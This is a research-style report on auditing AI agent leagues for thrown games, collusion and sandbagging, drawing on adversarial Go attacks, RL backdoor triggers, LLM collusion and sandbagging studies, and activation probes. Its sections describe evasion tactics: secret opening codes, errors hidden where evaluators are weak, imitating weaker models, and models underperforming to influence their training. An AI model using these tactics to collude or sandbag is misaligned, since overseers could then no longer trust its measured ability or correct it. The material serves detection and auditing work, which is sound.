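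A value network learns from the results of past games, including thrown ones. Suppose B is as strong as A but throws 60% of their games, and B can recognise A from its opening. B wins half of the remaining 40%, so its estimate of its chance of winning will settle near 0.20 at the start of each game. If B can also tell which games it will throw, its estimate in those games will start near zero. A disastrous move might then lower the estimate only from 0.05 to 0.01, and the procedure would record a loss of 0.04, whereas an estimate based on honest play would have given a loss of 0.48.

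However, this low starting estimate is a clue. An evaluator that has never seen these agents' games would give B about a 50% chance. The gap between the two estimates is the league's closest counterpart to suspicious betting odds, because B's network has inside information that the outside evaluator lacks. An innocent explanation is that B has learned that it plays badly against A's style. To distinguish this from a thrown game, the auditor needs to grade B's moves with the outside evaluator and check whether B makes errors against A that it avoids in similar positions against others.

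### Random blunders and small errors

If random exploration gives an agent a 1% chance of a blunder on each move, it will make at least one in about 45% of 60-move games. The log should therefore include the probability the agent gave to each move. A blunder with a probability of 2% was probably bad luck in sampling, but one with a probability of 90% was the agent's normal choice. The auditor can do better by averaging the loss over all the moves the agent might have played, weighted by their probabilities. This removes the sampling luck but still includes the loss from a policy that becomes more random against one opponent.

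An agent can also lose without any single blunder. Twenty-four moves that each lose 0.02 add up to 0.48, the same loss as move 22. Adding up the losses over many games should catch this, while a search for blunders would miss it. But an evaluator may easily be wrong by 0.02 on a single move, so the auditor can't identify which moves were deliberate. An agent could hide its errors in parts of the game where the evaluator is inaccurate, much as one basketball player shaved points by easing off in defence.

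At the other extreme, one well-chosen error may be enough to throw a game. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the commission considered statistical methods very unlikely to detect cheating on a single move among top grandmasters. Turk and Polson found a similar limit in simulated games where the suspected player made 40 moves. When the player had engine help on five or fewer moves per game, their test had almost no chance of detecting it over 40 games. With help on 12 moves it succeeded 79% of the time, and with help on 20 it always did. These simulations tested engine-assisted play, so they are only a rough guide to deliberate losing, where a single mistake can weaken a position far more than a single good move can improve it.

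Turk and Polson also showed that a player can cheat without changing an overall score like Regan's by playing the best moves in the hardest positions and weaker ones elsewhere. A player throwing a game could do the reverse, playing accurately when little depends on the move and badly at the decisive moment, and still match the engine's moves at a normal rate. Measuring losses in winning chances helps detect this because it gives decisive mistakes more weight.

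### An independently trained evaluator

The auditor should grade moves with an evaluator trained separately from the league, and use the agent's own estimates only for comparison. In chess, Stockfish can do this. For a new game, the developers would have to train an evaluator from different starting weights, without any games played by the league's agents. Even then, the evaluator can make the same mistakes as the agents, as Zhou found with language-model judges.

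The evaluator should also predict how agents of the relevant strength would do from a given position, because a perfect player might win a position that these agents would usually lose. The auditor can check the evaluator's calibration on honest games from other sources.

An important move is worth checking directly. The auditor can restore the position at move 22 and have honest outside agents play 100 games after the agent's move and 100 after the best alternative. If the agent's side wins about 30 of the first group and 78 of the second, the difference is nearly eight standard errors. This confirms that the move was a serious mistake, though it can't show why the agent made it. The check also works for language models, which often have no value estimate, and it doesn't depend on their written reasoning.

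Unlike sports investigators, the people running a league can create known cases of throwing. They can train a few copies to lose to particular opponents, some by one large blunder and others by many small errors, and mix their games with honest ones. The auditor could then calculate error rates, which betting monitors lack, from the share of planted games the procedure finds and the number of honest games it flags. These rates would apply only to the kinds of throwing the developers thought to plant.

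## Measuring exploitability with a trained attacker

Planted examples test an audit only against the kinds of throwing that someone thought of. To avoid assuming how agents throw games, the auditor can train a new opponent to beat an agent by any means the rules allow, and record how well the opponent does. If thrown games have left the agent with weaknesses that its usual opponents don't exploit, the new opponent may find them.

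### Best responses, exploitability and NashConv

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. An agent's *exploitability* is how much a best response gains against it beyond the value of the game under perfect play. For a two-player zero-sum game,

$$e(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where u(π′, π) is an attacker's average score with strategy π′ against the agent's strategy π, and v is what the attacker would average if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0.

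Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker could always make the same move:

| Attacker's move | Wins | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

No mix of these moves does better than the best single move, so always playing paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. The player still breaks even against anyone who chooses the three moves equally often, so a league made up only of such opponents would never reveal the weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason for measuring exploitability, which is that an agent can do well in tests against fixed opponents by learning their flaws, yet be easy to beat in other ways.

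*NashConv* extends the measure to a whole set of strategies, one for each player. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay the same:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The sum is zero only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If two rock-heavy players meet, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) calls this sum exploitability, while *Modular Discovery* divides it by the number of players, which gives 0.25. An auditor comparing published figures should check which definition each paper uses.

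### From exact calculation to a trained attacker

In a small game, a computer can find the best response exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) records what the trained network would do in every situation it could face, then works through the whole game tree to find each player's best response. If the game has hidden information, the attacker must make the same move in all positions it can't tell apart. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that finding the exact best response takes about 30 to 90 seconds for some three-by-three board games in which players can't see each other's moves.

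Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any computer to work through. For large games, researchers usually compare agents head to head instead, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But those results can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A good record against the available opponents is also weak evidence of how an agent would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

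The alternative is to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the agent. The attacker's score is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well. Earlier methods relied on rules of thumb specific to poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with reinforcement learning and a search that looks ahead using the opponent's own policy. One target was a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, playing Go. The attacker won 90% of games when the program chose moves without searching ahead, and 65% when it examined 800 positions before each move. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the program's exploitability was at least about 0.8 without search and 0.3 with it.

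A low score is harder to interpret. Either the agent has few weaknesses or the attacker failed to find them.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights. Their attacker started from random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved, because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished program.

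The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Researchers trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker, so it wasn't winning by being better at Go than KataGo.

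KataGo was frozen while the attacker trained, so it had no chance to learn to collude with the attacker. But an auditor who saw only these games might conclude that KataGo was throwing them, because it beat strong players and lost to a weak one, blundering in positions where it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often that estimate collapsed just one move before the capture. An outside evaluator might not have helped the auditor, because people have used the same trick to beat other leading Go programs.

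### Defences that stopped only the old attacker

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The last column of the table below shows how often the defended program lost to an attacker trained or retrained against it, and how many positions the program examined per move.

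| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training from positions in the known attack | None to the original attacker | 91% at 512 positions; 56% for a later version at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then the defender | A few percent | 81% at 512 positions; 4% at 4,096 |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 positions | 78% at 65,536 positions |

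The attacker that won 91% of games used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, after which it couldn't legally recapture. Most of the others found new versions of the ring attack. The 81% attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It did poorly when the defender searched more, but the last attacker from the nine rounds, which used 26% of the defender's training compute, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions. The defences therefore increased the compute needed for attacks but didn't prevent them.

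These results also show that a failed attack can make a defender look stronger than it is. Three of the nine defenders seemed fairly hard to beat because the attackers trained against them did badly, but the ninth attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training, and that those defenders were no stronger than the rest.

Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. An agent that only faces opponents that play as it does may never reach the positions it misjudges.

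### Training against a population

If self-play is the cause, a wider range of opponents might help. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one agent against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against the agent, then the agent trained against all of them, and the cycle repeated. Czempin and Gleave then measured how long a new attacker had to train before it outperformed the finished agent.

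In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and attackers learned to beat them in under 15 million steps on average. Attackers needed almost twice as long against agents that had trained with 80 opponents. But training those opponents increased the computation about 80-fold, and attackers that continued training still beat these agents on average.

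The attackers' average results against the self-play agents, by contrast, got worse after about 20 million steps. An auditor who looked only at attackers trained for 50 million steps might therefore have rated self-play as safer. Recording the whole training curve is better than recording the result at a single number of steps.

Results differed in a second game, Simple Push, where two opponents protected the agent about as well as 16, perhaps because the game has only a few sensible strategies. Attackers couldn't beat even the self-play agents in the original version of the game. They succeeded after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send any of 50 meaningless symbols to the other. The symbols didn't affect the score, and a perfect player would have ignored them, but attackers could use them to confuse agents that hadn't learned to ignore them. An auditor should therefore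 let the attacker use every channel the league's agents have, including free text.

Training against a varied population of opponents protects an agent only if those opponents try to win. If most of the 80 opponents threw their games, the agent would get little practice against the strategies they could have used. Attackers should then succeed almost as quickly as they do against an agent trained by self-play.

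### What an attack can reveal about collusion

In the earlier matchmaking example, B's thrown games hid the learner's undefended base while the learner's win rate in the league rose. A new attacker gains nothing by cooperating with B and would be rewarded for attacking the base. If the attacker wins easily while the learner's league results keep improving, those results are a poor measure of the learner's strength.

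The attack can't show why the weakness exists. KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum, though nobody suspects it of collusion. To interpret high exploitability, the auditor needs a comparison, such as a second league with the same game, budget and training method but randomly chosen opponents. If agents from the suspect league are much easier to exploit, something in that league's matches has harmed their training. Possible causes include thrown games and ordinary loss of variety.

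Each opponent's win rate against an agent, already recorded in the payoff matrix, is also a lower bound on that agent's exploitability. Suppose A, which wasn't trained specifically to beat B, wins 90% of its games against B, while several attackers trained only to beat B reach 60%. A's higher win rate could come from a style of play that the attackers never discovered, or from a signal that makes B lose.

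### Secret signals

Such a signal can defeat the measurement completely. Suppose B plays matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and normally chooses each move equally often, so no opponent can beat it on average. But if the opponent's first ten moves match a secret code, B plays rock for the remaining 990 rounds. A partner that knows the code breaks even during the opening and then plays paper, for an average of

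$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 990 \times 1}{1000} = 0.99$$

points per round. B's true exploitability is therefore 0.99, when the highest possible value is 1.

An attacker without the code has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible openings to try. Playing at random, it has about a 16% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 10,000 matches. Random play also breaks even against constant rock, so the attacker gains only if it detects the change and switches to paper. Even if it always does this, its average score over random openings is only 0.99/59,049, or about 0.00002 points per round, so the measured exploitability is almost zero.

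More training helps less than it would with an ordinary weakness, because reinforcement learning usually improves a strategy in small steps, and here getting nine of the ten moves right earns no more than getting none right. In this game the auditor could try all 59,049 openings, and an exact calculation would find the code. A 20-move code would raise the number of openings to about 3.5 billion, and in Go even ten moves by one player can be played in more than 10²⁵ different sequences.

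Southampton's programs recognised their teammates by their opening moves, and researchers have since built hidden triggers into neural networks. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trained agents for four competitive games to play badly after certain moves by the opponent, which cut their win rate by 17% to 37%. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a method for detecting such agents, also covers agents that respond to the trigger by moving at random or standing still, which an auditor might mistake for a technical fault. A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes triggers that would look normal in the game but almost never occur by chance. People planted the triggers in all of these studies, so the results show that a network can hide a trigger but give little evidence of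 how often self-play would produce one.

Agents can also avoid detection without a signal. Suppose B throws the first game to any opponent, and after that throws a game only when the opponent has just thrown one to B. An attacker that always tries to win gets one free win and then meets honest play. Over 100 games, that win adds about 0.01 to the attacker's average score, so the score would barely reflect B's rule, even though two agents following it could trade wins indefinitely.

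### When collusion is a best response

In the prisoner's dilemma tournament described earlier, a program that always cooperates is highly exploitable, because a constant defector earns 5 points against it every round. Against tit for tat, a constant defector earns 5 points once and then 1 point per round, or 104 over 100 rounds, while a cooperator earns 3 points per round, or 300. If the players don't know when the match will end, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate with it. Two tit for tat players could therefore have a NashConv of zero and still be colluding against everyone else.

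*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) tested this in a pricing game where two firms repeatedly set prices and both earn more if both keep prices high. Luo and colleagues trained pairs of pricing programs with two learning methods. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each price in each situation, and UCB favours prices that have earned well or have rarely been tried. Each method produced 1,000 programs. A program's choice depended only on the two prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices per firm, there were only 225 situations, so it was practical to calculate best responses directly.

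They then compared what the program and its best response earned. If the best response earned much more, it was exploiting the program. If both earned little, the program was competing. If both earned a lot, even an opponent maximizing only its own profit did best by colluding, as happened with some Q-learning programs. UCB programs colluded with their training partners, but best responses could often exploit them.

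So a best-response test can expose a naive colluder in such a game while passing one that punishes defection. The auditor also has to look at what both players earn. Luo and colleagues measured this with a *collusion index*:

$$\text{CoI} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N}$$

Here r̄ is the firms' average profit, r̄ᴺ is their profit under competition and r̄ᴹ is their profit if they set prices together like a monopoly. An index of 0% means full competition and 100% means full collusion. The index could exceed 80% for Q-learning pairs that had trained together, with little or no further learning. It was about 70% in one equilibrium and 50% in another when each firm chose its own strategy and Luo and colleagues kept training partners apart. Collusion did not persist when the firms had unequal production costs. An auditor could make the same comparison in a league by separating agents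 that trained together and checking whether their joint results fall.

Luo and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT5-mini. Without a record of earlier play, it mostly charged the competitive price. Two versions whose prompts included a history of successful cooperation earned close to the full collusive profit over 50-round matches, and one of them could restore cooperation after a long spell of competition. So for language models, a best response found with an empty prompt may not apply once the prompt contains a match history.

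Pricing programs don't throw games, so this is indirect evidence about a competitive league. But if selection lets two partners survive at the expense of others, both could benefit from trading wins, much as pricing programs benefit from high prices. An attacker rewarded only for winning games would miss that benefit. The auditor should also train an agent whose reward is its own survival, to look for a best response to the selection rule.

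### Running the attack

The main attacker should start from random weights so that it inherits nothing from the league. AlphaStar's exploiters play a similar role during training, but they belong to the population under investigation and could share its habits. For a suspected pair, A and B, it is worth adding a second attacker that starts from a copy of A and trains only to beat B. If A has learned a signal, the copy may retain it. If this attacker wins much sooner than equally strong attackers that started elsewhere, the auditor has a reason to examine its openings.

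Training several attackers is better than training one, because a single attacker can get stuck. Martin and Sandholm's method for finding equilibria keeps a group of candidate best responses and gives the most successful ones the most weight in training. The others still receive some weight because an early leader could otherwise stop them from improving. After choosing the best attacker, the auditor should report its win rate from new games, because the games used to choose it can overstate its skill. If ten attackers each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games each, the luckiest will appear to win about 58%.

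The auditor should fix the computing budget for training the attacker in advance and use the same budget for every agent being compared. A large enough budget might produce an attacker that is a stronger player overall, so the attacker should also play some ordinary opponents. If the attacker beats the agent but loses to players the agent beats, as happened with KataGo, it has found a specific weakness.

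Match histories are the best help against secret signals. If B used its code in 20 of 200 recorded games with A, the attacker can replay A's openings from those games instead of searching through 59,049. It can also start training from later positions in the recorded games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that starting from recorded data helped agents reach low exploitability in games that are hard to explore, but can bias what they learn when information is hidden. The auditor should therefore measure the finished attacker in complete games from the normal start. Using match histories fails if the agents' code changes from match to match or if the log contains no game in which they used it.

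To follow a league over time, the auditor has to train or retrain attackers against each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that their attacks didn't always carry over between KataGo's checkpoints. After KataGo trained on the ring positions, the old attacker lost all 50 games in one test, which would have made the weakness seem to have disappeared. With further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even though KataGo was examining many more positions per move. The computing power needed to reach a fixed win rate is a more useful record, as in this invented league:

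| Checkpoint | League rating | Computing time for an attacker to win 60% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 1500 | 40 GPU-days |
| Day 20 | 1700 | 90 GPU-days |
| Day 30 | 1900 | 35 GPU-days |

The agent's rating rises by the same amount in each period, but the agent becomes much easier to exploit after day 20. The auditor should repeat the attacks with different random seeds to make sure this change isn't due to luck in the attacker's training. If the change persists, the auditor should check which opponents the agent stopped meeting, or started beating, between days 20 and 30.

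## Changing the match and testing for hidden ability

Match records and trained attackers can reveal a suspicious weakness but not its cause. An auditor who controls the matches can look for the cause by replaying them with one thing changed.

### Hiding names and swapping openings

Suppose B wins 30% of its games against A when the ratings predict 50%. The auditor freezes both agents and, before each new game, uses a random number to decide whether B sees A's name or a neutral label. As with randomised stakes, the two groups of games should then differ only in the label B sees. If B wins 30% of 500 games with the name shown and 50% of 500 games with it hidden, the difference is more than six standard errors, and hiding the name caused it. The auditor couldn't learn this from league records alone, because the matchmaker didn't pair the agents at random.

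The experiment identifies what causes B to lose, but not B's motive. A language model might play timidly against a name it associates with a famous champion. The auditor can check this by swapping A's name with that of an unrelated agent of the same strength. If B loses to whichever agent has A's name, the name is causing the losses, rather than A's play.

A network that sees only the board might still recognise A from its opening. To test this, the auditor can have one agent play the opening and another take over. In this invented example, C is an honest agent as strong as A:

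| | A plays the rest | C plays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **A's opening** | B wins 30% | B wins 31% |
| **C's opening** | B wins 50% | B wins 49% |

B loses after A's opening no matter who takes over from A, so the opening moves affect the result. They may just be good moves. To check, the auditor can have honest agents of B's strength play B's side from the same positions. If they win half their games, the positions are fair and the problem is how B responds to the opening.

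B could still be weak in that kind of position without throwing the game. In chess, different move orders often lead to the same position, so the auditor can reach it through a different order. This would remove any signal carried by the order of the moves, but B would still play badly if it were weak in the position. The check can't detect a signal contained in the position itself.

### Offering language models a way to collude

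Researchers can offer language models a way to collude and record which models use it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) did this in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and a failed challenge raises the challenger's risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a shared river.

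Zeng and Rudzicz offered each model a private channel to one other player, or private strategic hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, they told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

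Those two refusals depended on the wording. When the offer described the same tools neutrally and didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Under the same wording, both models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to at most 16%. An auditor who tests only one wording could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model, depending on the wording chosen.

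Some models' behaviour also depended on the goal they were given. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when its instructions told it to maximise survival and points. Without that instruction, it accepted them only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. Competitive training rewards winning, so tests that leave out the goal may underestimate how readily an agent would collude in a league.

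Four small models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the colluders' challenge rate from 97.6% to 30.7%, while their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their 1,869 private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Sparing a partner this way is close to throwing a game, because the player gives up a chance to catch a bluff. The hints are weaker evidence of what the models would choose, because they told the players to spare their partners, while players with the channel worked out the arrangement themselves.

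### Plans that agents don't carry out

In Liar's Bar the players' promises matched their play, but an agent may discuss collusion without acting on it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in cooperative tasks such as dividing up software work. They picked two agents at random and gave them a secret channel, without suggesting a use for it. Nineteen models did the tasks with and without the channel, using the same ten random seeds in both conditions.

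A judge model scored the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The channel raised the average score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues also measured whether the pair gained an advantage, by comparing how much reward the pair and the other agents each missed through their choices. The advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect was not detectable. They call planning without matching action "collusion on paper". In another test, they told pairs of Kimi-K2 agents to favour each other and let them act first, but the agents still passed up choices that would have helped them.

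These agents were supposed to cooperate, so the result may not carry over to opponents in a contest. The secret channel also let the pair exchange more information, and Nakamura and colleagues couldn't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. A league could separate the two by giving some pairs an extra public channel of the same size.

An auditor who finds a suspicious message can test it by replaying the match with the private channel closed and checking whether the results change. If they don't, the agents may have made a plan they never carried out, or they may be coordinating in some other way.

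### When the reward stops or the partner changes

Removing the incentive or replacing the partner can be a misleading test when agents remember earlier matches. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language models that checked each other's verdicts on computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject. Agents were rewarded for correctly judging whether their partner had done the task properly, which usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both accepted.

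The agents weren't opponents, but each waived a check on the other, much as two players might trade wins. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted for the second time, and then resumed that history under different conditions. Each pair could therefore be its own comparison. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change:

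| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, and a message names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and a new agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
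| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received the reward never colluded. The reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. An auditor who removed the reward and saw little change would therefore have been wrong to clear these agents of collusion.

The result for replacement could mislead in a different way, because the pairs stopped colluding only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new, the figure stayed at 73%. In a league, B might also keep throwing games to whoever replaces A, and the auditor might mistake this for ordinary weakness. A better comparison is between B with its match history and a copy of B without it, both playing the same newcomer.

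Replacing one agent often failed to stop the collusion for long while the reward continued. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, while entirely new pairs colluded that soon in 2 of 15. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so keeping an old agent couldn't increase the rate. When the replacement was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

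Clearing only part of the memory was also unreliable. Cahyono separately removed the past chat, the agents' private notes and the reasons for their verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part, so an auditor who wants a clean comparison has to remove the whole history.

The agents might have been repeating their earlier answers. To test this, Cahyono cut some histories off before the first joint acceptance, when most of the verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of the first 90 verdicts, so their earlier rejections hadn't made them keep rejecting.

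Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. Two trial experiments with market games failed because new agents didn't begin by competing, so there was no honest behaviour to return to. A league descended from one ancestor could have the same problem, since even a copy with no match history might throw games.

### Telling sandbagging from honest weakness

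Replays can't expose an agent that sandbags in every game, so the auditor has to draw out its hidden skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investigators can do this with language models.

One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two did worse on some tasks unless their input contained a hidden password, which let the first team prove that they had the ability. The other three were honest, but the first team had chosen or trained them to confuse the second team. The second team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also train them. To be right about a model, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% if the model was a sandbagger and at most 50% if it was honest.

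| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

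The investigators judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The scoring rules encouraged extreme probabilities, so the investigators were probably less sure than the probabilities they reported suggest.

Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but they still mistakenly found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. An auditor could make the same mistake with a weak league agent that has a large network or a long training run.

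Cedar went undetected because the first team had trained it to reproduce a weaker model's probabilities for each next word. Its mistakes looked like those of a model that really was weak, so reading its answers revealed nothing. Changing the prompt didn't help either, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

The most successful method was to train each model on a single correct answer to the task. Cedar improved sharply wherever it had been holding back. The investigators didn't have time to try the method on Oak during the contest, but later tests showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training overstated how much skill Oak had been hiding. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its puzzle score, much as the improvement of the debaters described earlier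 did not carry over to health questions.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. The method is therefore better at restoring hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. That may be enough for developers who only want strong agents, but an auditor also needs to know whether a model deliberately underperformed earlier.

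In tic-tac-toe, the only game in the study, most models scored close to 100% after training on one successful game, whether or not they had been sandbagging, so a high score did not show that a model had hidden its ability. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could repeat the moves it had seen. In a league, the auditor should test the trained copy against new opponents and openings, and compare its improvement with that of honest agents that started at the same strength.

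The study can't give reliable error rates because it had only ten models, across a practice round and the main contest, and one team of investigators. Its sandbaggers also held back out of a fixed habit that their trainers had taught them. Models that decide for themselves when to hold back might be easier to catch, because they reason about it, or harder, because they adapt to the test.

### Monitors, noise and fine-tuning

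Jang and colleagues had better results with similar tests on models they had trained to hold back on chosen tasks even when reinforcement learning rewarded success. A monitoring model that saw only the final answers reliably distinguished these models from smaller, honestly weak ones. The tests probably worked better than they did on Cedar because Jang's models had learned to plan their errors, such as subtle bugs in working code, while Cedar copied a weak model's natural mistakes. The honest models in this comparison also had no odd habits to confuse the monitor.

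Fine-tuning on good examples quickly brought the hidden ability back. Accuracy on biology questions rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps, while recovery on programming tasks took about 80 to 100 steps. But Jang and colleagues had thousands of examples for the biology test, and an auditor of a new game may have very few games known to be both strong and honest.

Another test adds small random changes to a network's weights. This usually makes an honest model worse, but it may disrupt a habit of holding back before it damages the underlying skill. In Jang's programming test, moderate noise raised accuracy when the cue for holding back was present and lowered it when the cue was absent. The effect was much less clear in Taylor and colleagues' models. At the best noise level, accuracy averaged 1.09 times its normal value on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it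 was performing well. Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to inflate both figures, so a small rise is poor evidence against any one agent.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether twelve frontier models would deliberately underperform without being trained to. The models answered virology questions and could find files about their own training. When the files gave only basic information, a judge model classified 17.9% of the responses as deliberate underperformance meant to influence that training. The figure was 23.3% when the files also explained why the test mattered and how its results would affect the model. Such responses were rare when the basic information came in the prompt instead. Many models reasoned about their training and then answered normally. This is a reason for a league to record which files an agent can open, since an agent that reads the selection rules could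 play differently.

Written reasoning helped expose many of these cases, but it is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

### Probing internal activity

An auditor with access to a network's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations from known cases. The simplest kind finds a direction d that separates colluding agents from honest ones, and gives a new agent with activations z the score

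$$s = z \cdot d$$

A higher score means that the agent's activity looks more like that of the known colluders.

The investigators in the sandbagging contest used probes trained on honest and dishonest statements. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when it blundered, so a high score in a single game would have been hard to interpret.

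Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, combined scores from several agents. They trained their probes on 50 committee scenarios, in each of which four language models voted on a decision. Each scenario had an honest version and one in which some of the agents had secretly agreed to steer the vote. One way to combine the scores is to take the highest. Another, for a group with two suspected colluders, compares the top two scores with the bottom two:

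$$S = \frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}$$

If one group scores 1.2, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.0, and another scores 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, both have the same highest score. But S is 2.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, because the first splits clearly into two pairs. The highest score might work better if only one agent had an unusual score. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of signal, and none of their methods was best on every task.

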